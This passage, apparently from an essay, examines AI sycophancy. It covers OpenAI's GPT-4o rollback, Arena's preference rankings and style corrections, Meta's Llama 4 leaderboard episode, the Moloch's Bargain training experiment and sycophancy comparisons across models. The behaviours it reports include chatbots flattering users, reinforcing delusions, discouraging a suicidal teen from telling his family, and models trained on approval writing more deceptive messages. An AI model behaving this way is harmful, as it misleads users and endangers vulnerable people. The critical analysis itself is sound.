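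OpenAI thus withdrew, after a few days, a version that had won on the company's own measures of user approval. This is evidence against the simple view that competition forces every provider to flatter as much as users will reward. But the flattery was blatant enough for people to mock, and the milder version that OpenAI restored as the default for hundreds of millions of people was sycophantic too. That version, called GG, was first released in late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

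### What became of OpenAI's promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat a model's behaviour as a possible reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain even small updates. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised changes to training and the system prompt, more ways for users to give feedback before a release, and a choice of personalities.

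By the autumn of 2025, ChatGPT users could choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". The default model also changed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5, released in August 2025, as less validating than its predecessor and more willing to push back on delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists working with the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. This is good evidence that ChatGPT handles crises differently, but weaker evidence about whether it tells a healthy person that his business will fail.

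The promise that bears most directly on HH is to block a launch when experts object but users approve. Outsiders can't easily check this, because if OpenAI keeps the promise, the rejected model never appears and the public may never hear of the dispute. The promise to weight long-term satisfaction heavily is also hard to verify, because OpenAI didn't say how it would measure satisfaction or over what period. Daily use remained a goal, and an internal "Code Orange" memo that October set a target for increasing it.

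### How votes become a ranking

Some measures of approval are public. The best-known preference leaderboard is Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Anyone can enter a request there and read responses from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one response or declares a tie, and then learns which models wrote them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain why Arena doesn't simply rank models by the share of votes they win. A model that mostly faced weak opponents would look too good. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength that best accounts for all the results, including those of opponents' opponents. On the usual scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

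$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are their scores. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes.

A single score favours models that most people find acceptable. Suppose 40% of voters always prefer a candid model and 60% always prefer its agreeable rival. The candid model would score about 70 points lower, enough to put it many places down a crowded leaderboard. Yet the 40% might be loyal customers who would pay well for it, and a provider that looked only at the ranking would overlook them.

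The calculation does not check whether the winning answer was correct. Voters can check, but they may not have the time or knowledge. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. It proposed judging accuracy separately from other qualities, which made evaluations by language models more accurate but did not significantly improve those by crowdworkers.

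Arena analysed its own votes by having a Google model sort responses by tone. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral responses lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative responses beat them 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them and enjoy the insults.

If the advantage came from tone alone, a cheerful model that faced only neutral rivals would gain about 100 points. Arena acknowledges that tone may not explain all of the advantage, because better models could also happen to be more cheerful. Tone is not the same as sycophancy, but Arena's tone categories partly mix manner with content. In its instructions, Arena described a negative tone as including mild criticism and a very positive one as highly encouraging, so some candid answers may have counted as negative because they criticised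 something.

Voters also reward ability. In a preliminary draft, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) used Arena votes to estimate what people value in an assistant. Voters preferred models that scored high on tests of knowledge and reasoning. They also liked a positive tone and strongly disliked negative or tentative answers. This is a problem for candour, because an honest adviser often has to admit that the evidence is unclear. Responses from OpenAI's and Google's models became more assertive over time, while those from Anthropic's stayed about the same. The change could be a reaction to users' tastes, or the newer models may have had more reason to be confident.

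Caoui estimates that the benefit users got from assistants rose by 38% to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025. More capable models account for about 61% of that gain for the average user and 71% in coding. In practical guidance, 44% to 47% of the gain comes from tone, readability and formatting. Developers can therefore gain more by changing an assistant's manner when it gives advice than when it writes code. Users also have the most trouble checking advice.

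### Correcting scores for style

Arena has tried to separate manner from quality. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added measures of style to the calculation, including length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages. In simplified form, with length alone,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}\right)$$

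Here $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability, $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, and $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of their answers. The calculation estimates the strengths and $\gamma$, the advantage of a longer answer, together. It uses the relative difference in length because readers hardly notice 20 extra words in a 500-word answer but do notice them in a 20-word answer.

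Length mattered far more than the other features. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Arena later added emoji and tone to the correction, after which Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped and Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's rival leaderboard, described in the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, also corrects for style.

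The corrections can discount real differences in quality. An answer that works through the supplier's price and the clerk's savings needs more words than "great idea", and Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may really be better. The corrections can also miss the effect of agreeing with the user. If two answers have the same length, layout and neutral tone, but voters prefer the one that tells the clerk his plan is sound, the model that wrote it is rated as stronger. A provider could therefore remove emoji from its model's answers and still improve its ranking by having the model agree with users.

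### Llama 4 and private testing

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, as Willison recorded. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users who tried the public release soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers seen on the leaderboard.

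LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental model consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews. Meta said it had optimised the experimental version for conversation and often tries different variants. In *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, heise notes in Meta's defence that the rules did not forbid customised models and that the model's name contained the word "experimental".

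The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the fall in rank doesn't measure the effect of emoji alone. The episode does show that Meta thought it worthwhile to build a model for voters. The version voters liked so much served mainly as an advertisement, since Meta gave developers a different one.

Singh and colleagues analysed two million contests between models and found that LMArena let some companies test several unnamed models, then publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 before the release of Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories. Several of them have a stake in the findings because they work at Cohere, an AI company that had submitted its own models to the leaderboard and felt disadvantaged there. They also tested their claims on the live site.

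In one test, researchers entered the same model in a public ranking twice under different names. The entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Since the entries were identical, the difference was due to chance. The researchers also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In both cases, a company that published only the higher score would have gained places.

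Testing more variants gives a company more chances of a lucky score. The margins of error in the first test imply that chance typically moves a score by about 10 points. If a company entered 27 identical models under those conditions, the best would on average score about 20 points above its true level. That advantage should fade as visitors cast more votes on the released model, but any advantage from real differences between the variants would last. If the variants differ slightly in how much they please people, the published one will probably be among the most pleasing, just as HH was the favourite among OpenAI's candidates.

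Contests also give companies training data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the leaderboard's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on a test resembling the leaderboard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Visitors' preferences can therefore influence a model through training as well as through the choice of which version to publish.

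### What developers gain from the ranking now

Arena became a large business despite these criticisms. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI laboratory uses it and that its paid evaluation service has annualized revenue of $100 million. LMArena had earlier reported more than 300 pre-release tests of models, so developers evidently want to know what users think of a model before committing to it.

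A high rank isn't necessary for commercial success. In the week to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general ranking with 1527 points, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Google, Meta and Anthropic held all of the top ten places, although OpenAI's ChatGPT was the most widely used assistant. OpenAI did better with programmers. In October its GPT-5.5 entered the general ranking in 29th place, while GPT-6 Astra was second on the list for website design, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Many people probably stay with ChatGPT out of habit or because of its price and familiar name, and may never look at a leaderboard.

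Competition at the top is still close enough for small differences in manner to matter. Only 26 points separated first place from tenth in November, so the leader would win about 54 of every 100 votes against the tenth-placed model. Six of the top ten models were versions of Claude. Anthropic's models had ranked lower in the early analyses, before the corrections for style, so a provider whose models are less effusive can still rank highly, although the newer Claude models may be more effusive than their predecessors.

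### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train models directly on an audience's choices. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, sell products from real Amazon descriptions, campaign for real candidates from their biographies, and write social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

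For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two competing messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different life stories, who each explained their reactions and chose one of the messages. The researchers then trained the model to write more messages like the winner. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each message. GPT-4o checked the resulting messages for false claims and other harmful content.

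The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation. The sales and election figures each combine results from different models or training methods. Each comparison in the table uses the same model and the same training method, the one that included the audience's thoughts. The researchers tested each model on 1,024 items per task, and the last column uses that total to convert the change in the rate into a number of messages.

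| Task and type of deception | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after | Change per 1,024 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +4 |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +3 |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +16 |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +14 |
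| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +32 |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −23 |

Llama's 14% rise in misleading sales pitches is much less alarming than it sounds, because it amounts to about three more per thousand. GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times and flagged between 18 and 26 of them each time, so a difference of three is well within the variation between checks. The rise in election disinformation is more convincing because it occurred in both models. On social media, audiences preferred both trained models to the originals, although Qwen became much less truthful and Llama became more truthful.

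Some of the false claims were also minor. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description listed no material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article's figure was at least 78. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric, which rose in both models, but populist rhetoric isn't necessarily dishonest.

When El and Zou replaced the audience members' life stories with simple profiles of age, sex, education, income and place of residence, populism and misrepresentation in sales again increased. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Whether training on approval increases deception therefore depends partly on what the particular audience rewards.

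Simulated customers may be a poor guide to real ones, so El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches from the trained and untrained versions of Llama. People said the trained version's pitch would make them more likely to buy in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. The gain in persuasiveness carried over to human readers, at least for sales. But those readers didn't spend any money or receive a product that failed to match its description.

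El and Zou suggest that training on human feedback might produce less deception, because real customers can return a product, leave a bad review or look up the facts. The experiment also concerned persuasion, not advice. A seller wants to close a sale, whereas an assistant's provider usually wants the user to come back next month. This gives the provider more reason to avoid lies, but only those the user will discover.

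## How lawsuits, user protest and rivals changed ChatGPT's manner

After OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025, it made the assistant less agreeable in August, warmer again within weeks, and more careful with distressed users in October. OpenAI's announcements and release notes record these changes. The evidence about the company's motives is weaker, because accounts of what managers told staff come from journalists who obtained internal messages or interviewed employees.

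### GPT-5 and the loss of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and described it in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. The company had collected examples that would normally lead a model to agree too much, and trained GPT-5 not to. On prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%.

OpenAI ran this test itself and chose prompts that invite flattery, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary user was flattered before or after. OpenAI also conceded in the announcement that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction, but said that GPT-5's other improvements kept conversations good. That is plausible, since participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* cared more about which model they had than about how much it agreed with them.

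OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on the day GPT-5 arrived, so users could not show which model they preferred by choosing between them. Willison (2025) reports in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint in a Reddit discussion with OpenAI's staff. Within 24 hours OpenAI restored GPT-4o for people who paid at least $20 a month, as VentureBeat reported. Free users did not get it back. Sam Altman admitted that the company had misjudged how much certain qualities of GPT-4o meant to its users.

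People had several reasons to protest besides any wish for flattery. The system that chooses which version of GPT-5 answers a request had failed for part of the first day, which, in Altman's words, made the model seem "way dumber". Early users reported mistakes in basic mathematics and logic, and inconsistent code. OpenAI had also taken away a product people relied on without giving them time to adjust, which annoys customers of any product.

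Surge AI, which sells human evaluations of models, avoided some of these problems by having people compare the models' answers directly. Its paid evaluators slightly preferred GPT-4o, although Surge AI described that model as a "sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as a "polite professional". They also marked both models down for sounding like a self-help pamphlet. Their preference for GPT-4o was much weaker than the feeling on Reddit, which suggests that the protesters were unusually attached to it.

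OpenAI later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". Both reasons are compatible with wanting candour. A novelist could miss GPT-4o's prose or its friendliness without wanting it to praise a bad chapter.

OpenAI then made GPT-5 friendlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the update added more phrases such as "good question" and "great start". OpenAI said it found no increase in flattery in internal tests. "Good question" may only be a polite opening, but "great start" is a judgment, and saying it to the payroll clerk about a business that loses money on every umbrella changes the content of the advice.

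### Delusions, deaths and legal claims

Some users wanted GPT-4o back, while others were suing over what it had told people. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died.

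Adam Raine, a California teenager who had been talking to ChatGPT about suicide, was one of those who died. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and, in its final messages, gave him practical instructions. His parents sued in August 2025. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

According to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, the Raines amended their complaint in October to allege that OpenAI had shortened safety testing and weakened its protections against self-harm to increase engagement. They also alleged that it had instructed the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed self-harm. These are one side's claims, but if a court accepted them, they would directly connect the pursuit of users with a death. By the end of November OpenAI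 faced five wrongful-death suits.

The cases reporters found are not enough to tell how common such crises are. OpenAI published estimates in October 2025 that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% expressed suicidal intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. Many of them would have been ill or lonely without ChatGPT. OpenAI based at least the first two rates on conversations held after GPT-5's release and published no matching figures for GPT-4o, so the estimates can't be used to tell whether a less agreeable model helped.

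Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) points out that OpenAI gave few details of its method, promised no regular updates and warned that later figures might not be comparable. The company could therefore report improvement that no outsider could check.

A company that judges a model by how often people return will count heavy users as successes, even if they are doing badly. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may turn to ChatGPT more, so the heavy use need not have caused the harm.

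A rival's assistant can sometimes limit the damage. Allan Brooks, a recruiter from the Toronto area, spent about 300 hours over 21 days with ChatGPT, which convinced him that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. He escaped the delusion after asking Google's Gemini, which put the chance that he was right at "approaching 0%", VentureBeat reports. But Gemini's answer didn't follow three weeks of enthusiastic conversation, so it doesn't prove that Google's product was more candid in general. A new conversation with ChatGPT might have helped too, though Brooks would still have had to doubt his discovery enough to ask.

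### What legal pressure can change

Liability gives a provider a reason to prevent flattery that leads to a death or a hospital stay. It protects the clerk much less, because he would have to prove that he resigned because of the assistant's advice, and his eight months of savings might not cover a lawyer's fees.

If a more agreeable assistant earned its provider an extra dollar a year from each of 800 million users, and each successful lawsuit cost the provider $10 million, it would take 80 such suits a year to cancel the gain. These amounts are invented, and lawsuits also bring bad publicity and attention from regulators. But if nearly all the suits come from people in crisis, the cheapest response is to make the assistant careful with users in crisis and leave it agreeable otherwise.

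OpenAI's changes that autumn mostly fit this pattern. It introduced parental controls at the end of September. On 3 October, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, it updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress and guide people toward help. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) credits the work with cutting responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. Clinicians who compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's found a smaller reduction in bad responses, between 39% and 52%. In up to 29% of cases, they disagreed about whether an answer was desirable.

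OpenAI also revised its Model Spec. The company's *Model Release Notes* describe new guidance on delusions and mania, under which the assistant should acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate beliefs. This is close to warm candour, but the rule covers people in distress, not everyone with a bad plan. Under another new section, the assistant should support users' ties with other people.

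Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, noticed that the second rule was hard to follow. In OpenAI's own example, a user says he prefers talking to ChatGPT over people. The sample reply tells him he deserves human company too, then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT feel better. The first part encourages him to see friends, but asking the question invites him to keep chatting and compliment the product.

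Public officials had meanwhile begun to press AI companies by letter, though a letter does a company little harm unless officials are ready to act on it. Attorneys general from 44 states had written to AI executives about harm to children, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware then wrote to OpenAI's board. In December 2025 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies specifically about sycophantic outputs, which affect adults too.

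Georgetown Law proposes measures that would go further in changing companies' incentives. Companies would separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue, and stop paying executives for design choices that raise retention through sycophancy. They would recall a chatbot if they couldn't control its dangerous sycophancy, and notify users exposed to it. These notices would inform people of flattery they had no way of noticing, which the market does poorly. Georgetown Law thinks companies are unlikely to adopt such measures voluntarily, since the measures may conflict with how they make money.

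### Code orange

Within weeks of the distress update, OpenAI's managers were worried that the safer ChatGPT was less appealing. In October Nick Turley, who runs the product, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

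This is the best available evidence that a provider thought a less agreeable assistant was bad for business, but it is only a report of an internal judgment. The account gives no figures showing that users came back less often, and "connecting" could refer to GPT-5's stiff prose as easily as to its readiness to disagree.

The target also did not require a return to flattery. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for November alone list group chats, a shopping assistant and more pictures in answers, any of which might bring people back daily without telling them they were right.

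But OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's manner. In mid-October Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax some restrictions, including the ban on erotic conversations for adults. GPT-5.1 followed on 12 November, and OpenAI described it as smarter and "more conversational". The company later confirmed that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had "directly shaped" this model and its successor, GPT-5.2. The documents therefore support a link between the August protest and the warmer models, but only the timing connects those models to the October memo.

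### Code red

Google released Gemini 3 in November to wide praise, and at the start of December Altman declared a "code red". He told staff that ChatGPT needed to be faster, more reliable and more personalised, according to the Associated Press's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, carried by Newsday. To free people for this work, he delayed advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and agents for health and shopping.

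Speed and reliability have little to do with agreement, but two other reported passages are more relevant. In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, Tangermann relays from the Journal that Altman wanted "better use of user signals" and wrote "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". Tangermann himself concludes that OpenAI was turning to user feedback to raise engagement, even if that made its models more sycophantic, but the quoted words don't settle whether he is right.

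There are good reasons to take seriously the concern that competition rewards agreeableness. OpenAI wanted to make better use of user feedback before the April update, and ended up with a model that flattered people. A high place on LMArena depends on pleasing strangers who vote on a few answers. A company in a hurry may also be more willing to trust its metrics over its own experts' unease, as OpenAI was in April.

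But user signals can also expose bad answers. OpenAI already trained the system that directs requests to different versions of GPT-5 on several signals, including how often users switched models and whether answers were correct. Since April, the company had also built tests for sycophancy. LMArena's corrections for style had reduced the reward for effusive answers.

Most of the visible competition was over ability. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2, released in mid-December, returned OpenAI to the top of many performance tests. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters that the model had been in development for months, so the memo cannot have prompted it. OpenAI planned to end the code red in late January, after eight weeks and a second large release.

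Altman postponed advertising because he feared losing users. Advertising would have given OpenAI a direct reason to lengthen conversations, so competition for users can weaken one incentive to flatter, at least for a while, even as it strengthens another.

### How many people still wanted GPT-4o

When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, Altman said it would watch usage before deciding how long to keep it. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It added that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 offered the personality improvements that GPT-4o's supporters had asked for.

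Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not give way. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a live podcast with Altman during which the host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving.

The small percentage is easy to misread. It is a share of all ChatGPT users, most of whom had no access to GPT-4o. If $q$ is the share of daily users who pay, the share who chose the model among those who could is

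$$\frac{0.1\%}{q}$$

If one in twelve daily users pays, 1.2% of paying daily users used GPT-4o. People who pay probably use ChatGPT on more days than others do, and if they make up a quarter of daily users, the share falls to 0.4%. In both cases, only a small minority of subscribers used GPT-4o, but their share was several times higher than the published figure suggests.

The figure also misses some demand for other reasons. GPT-4o was not the default, and when OpenAI brought older models back, subscribers had to turn on a setting to see them, according to TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users*. Most people never change settings. A subscriber who used GPT-5.2 for work and turned to GPT-4o once a week, say after a quarrel, would go uncounted on the other six days. The figure also leaves out anyone who had already left ChatGPT over the change.

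By January, OpenAI had spent five months making its newer models warmer, so the remaining GPT-4o users were those who still didn't find them warm enough. Someone who loved GPT-4o's manner in August but was content with GPT-5.2 in January counted as no longer wanting the old model, even though they had got much of what they asked for. The 0.1% therefore measures demand for one old model and is weak evidence about demand for agreeable assistants.

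Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1% was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write of hundreds of millions of daily users in 2025, which would make 0.1% several hundred thousand people. At $20 a month, 100,000 subscribers pay $24 million a year, which is a small sum for a company then valued at $500 billion but could sustain a much smaller one. OpenAI kept selling software developers access to GPT-4o, and some users began using it to rebuild the assistant for themselves.

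### Adjustments in 2026

OpenAI continued to adjust ChatGPT's manner after retiring GPT-4o. Its release notes for 2026 list frequent changes to the default models, which most people use.

| Date | Change OpenAI described | Bearing on candour |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 more conversational and better at adapting its tone | Warmer manner, with no stated change in content |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 "more measured and grounded", with the most important information first | Could bring bad news forward |
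| 3 March | GPT-5.3 with fewer needless caveats and dead ends | Could remove padding or useful warnings |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 with fewer teasers at the end of answers | Less pressure to keep talking |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 more natural and less long-winded | Mostly style |
| 18 August | Model Spec clarified on false or unsupported premises | Concerns correction directly |

These changes have not consistently made ChatGPT more agreeable. In March, OpenAI cut teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which tempt people to continue a conversation. A company that cared only about longer conversations would have kept them. Users evidently found such phrases irritating, and their complaints worked against keeping them.

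The changes to caveats are harder to judge. In January OpenAI had promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses". A health warning on a soup recipe is a nuisance, and dropping it harms nobody. But the man who skipped his brother's wedding might also call it preachy to be told that he owes an apology. A provider that trains its model on complaints about preaching needs some way other than the user's annoyance to tell these cases apart.

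Of these entries, only the August revision of the Model Spec deals directly with a user's mistaken assumptions. The Spec sets out intended behaviour, so the revision is evidence of what OpenAI wants, and tests are needed to show whether the models comply. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT in October 2026, its notes focused on interactive answers and faster delivery and did not mention tone.

### Did users leave because ChatGPT became less agreeable?

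ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 arrived and more than 800 million by the autumn, so the less agreeable model did not cause a mass departure. It might still have slowed growth, so the available usage figures don't establish whether competition rewards candour or agreeableness.

Kahn and colleagues cite SimilarWeb's estimates of website traffic. Visits to ChatGPT fell from about 6 billion in October 2025 to 5.844 billion in November, while visits to Gemini rose by 14.3% to 1.351 billion. ChatGPT's loss of roughly 156 million visits is close to Gemini's gain of about 169 million, which makes it look as if users moved from one to the other.

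However, November is a day shorter than October. ChatGPT had about 194 million visits a day in October and 195 million in November, so its daily traffic didn't fall. Gemini's rose by about 18%. The figures also leave out phone app use, and they count visits rather than people, so the same person could have begun using both assistants.

Gemini's growth had obvious causes other than its manner. Its monthly users rose from 450 million in July to 650 million by the third-quarter results, and during that time Google released Nano Banana, a popular image generator. Gemini 3 came out in November. Google can also place its assistant in nine products that each have more than a billion users. It is also unclear whether someone who wanted more agreement would have chosen Gemini, since benchmark results conflict on how sycophantic it is.

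Figures for businesses are no more helpful. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated OpenAI's share of the business market at 27%, behind Anthropic's 40% and ahead of Google's 21%. OpenAI disputes the estimate, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Companies also choose assistants for programming ability, security and price, and may pay little attention to a model's warmth.

OpenAI could come much closer to an answer than outsiders can. It rolled GPT-5 out gradually, so for several days some people had the new model while similar people still had the old one. If the order was close to random, OpenAI could compare how often the two groups returned over the following weeks to see whether the change drove users away, although the result would also reflect the broken routing system and everything else that was new in GPT-5. A cleaner test would give two groups versions of the same model that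 differ only in how readily they agree with users, and follow both groups for months. OpenAI routinely runs A/B tests but has not published one on this question.

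## What developers claim about candour, and what comparisons of models show

Few customers can test two versions of an assistant against each other, so most rely on what developers tell them and on tests that outsiders publish. Some of the developers' statements are much easier to check than others. A slogan about honesty commits a company to almost nothing. A launch claim that the new model flatters people less than the old one is more specific, but the developer often gives no method. A published test result includes a number and some account of how the company got it. OpenAI's Model Spec and similar documents are detailed, but they describe only how developers intend their models to behave.

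### What the companies promise

Elon Musk's company xAI advertises Grok as "maximally truth-seeking". The phrase could mean that Grok tells users unwelcome things about their plans, or that it says things about politics that rival assistants avoid. A customer who wants frank criticism of their plans could easily buy an assistant that is outspoken about politics instead.

When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it promised answers that tell people what they need to hear, not just what they want to hear. The promise didn't include a figure that customers could check. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it did publish such a figure, from its own test of sycophancy.

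Anthropic makes many of its claims in system cards, the long reports it publishes with new models. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It adds that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common. This admission is useful because a developer could lower a sycophancy score just by making its model more negative, even about good ideas.

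News coverage can also overstate developers' claims. The headline of *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) claims an improvement, but the article says there is little new to report on sycophancy. Opus 4.7 scored about the same as earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and noticeably better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. Anthropic ran the comparison with Petri 2.0, its own auditing tool, which scores how often and how badly a model misbehaves. The tool is open source, so rivals can repeat the test. The article also reports that Anthropic's expert testers found Opus 4.7 prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", a finding that a company interested only in advertising would have left out.

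### Fifty-four models that lean the user's way

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* makes the broadest comparison, covering models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral AI, Alibaba and xAI. The 60 opening messages came from the study's 30 decision tasks, with one message for each of the two ways a person might lean. In one task, a person decides how many dull counting jobs to take on for pay. If he leans towards more jobs, the extra money is a supporting consideration and the tedium an opposing one, and these roles swap if he leans towards fewer.

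All 54 models gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average. In separate ratings by another model, they also agreed with users and flattered them on average. Measured sycophancy had risen slightly since 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Even if the rise is real, models would take about ten years at that rate to become as sycophantic as the chatbot the researchers had deliberately made more sycophantic.

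This is fairly good evidence against a rapid race toward agreeableness. It is weaker evidence that competition has no effect, because by the start of 2024 models could already have become as agreeable as users like, and stayed that way. The analysis compares individual models and their release dates, not company averages, so it doesn't identify a developer whose models are consistently more candid.

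The method probably makes models look more alike than they are. The researchers asked for answers of about two sentences, which leaves little room for objections. They counted an answer as 50% supporting if it contained no considerations on either side, which happened in 24.4% of cases. If a model gave no considerations in a quarter of its answers and 65% supporting considerations in the rest, it would score about 61%. An answer like "Great choice, go for it!" would count as balanced on this measure, although it would score high for agreement and flattery.

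### Eleven models compared with people

Cheng and colleagues compared models with human advisers. They gave 11 models about 3,000 requests for personal advice, 2,000 forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and more than 6,000 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone. They then calculated

$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{replies that explicitly approve}}{\text{replies that explicitly approve} + \text{replies that explicitly disapprove}}$$

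According to the published summary, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points, averaged across all three tests, rather than a relative increase. On the advice questions, the models' rates average about 87% and the human rate was 39%, a gap of 48 percentage points. The models therefore approved more than twice as often as people did on those questions.

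The human advisers were professional columnists and Reddit users whose replies were popular, and both may be blunter than most people's friends. The models sided with the user on 51% of the forum posts. The human rate on those posts was zero by design, because the researchers had chosen posts where the verdict went against the user.

The models differed much more on harmful actions than on ordinary advice, as these figures from the Cheng and colleagues preprint show.

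| Model | Endorsement rate, advice | Endorsement rate, harmful actions | Replies on harmful actions with no explicit verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78.5% | 28.9% | 73.5% |
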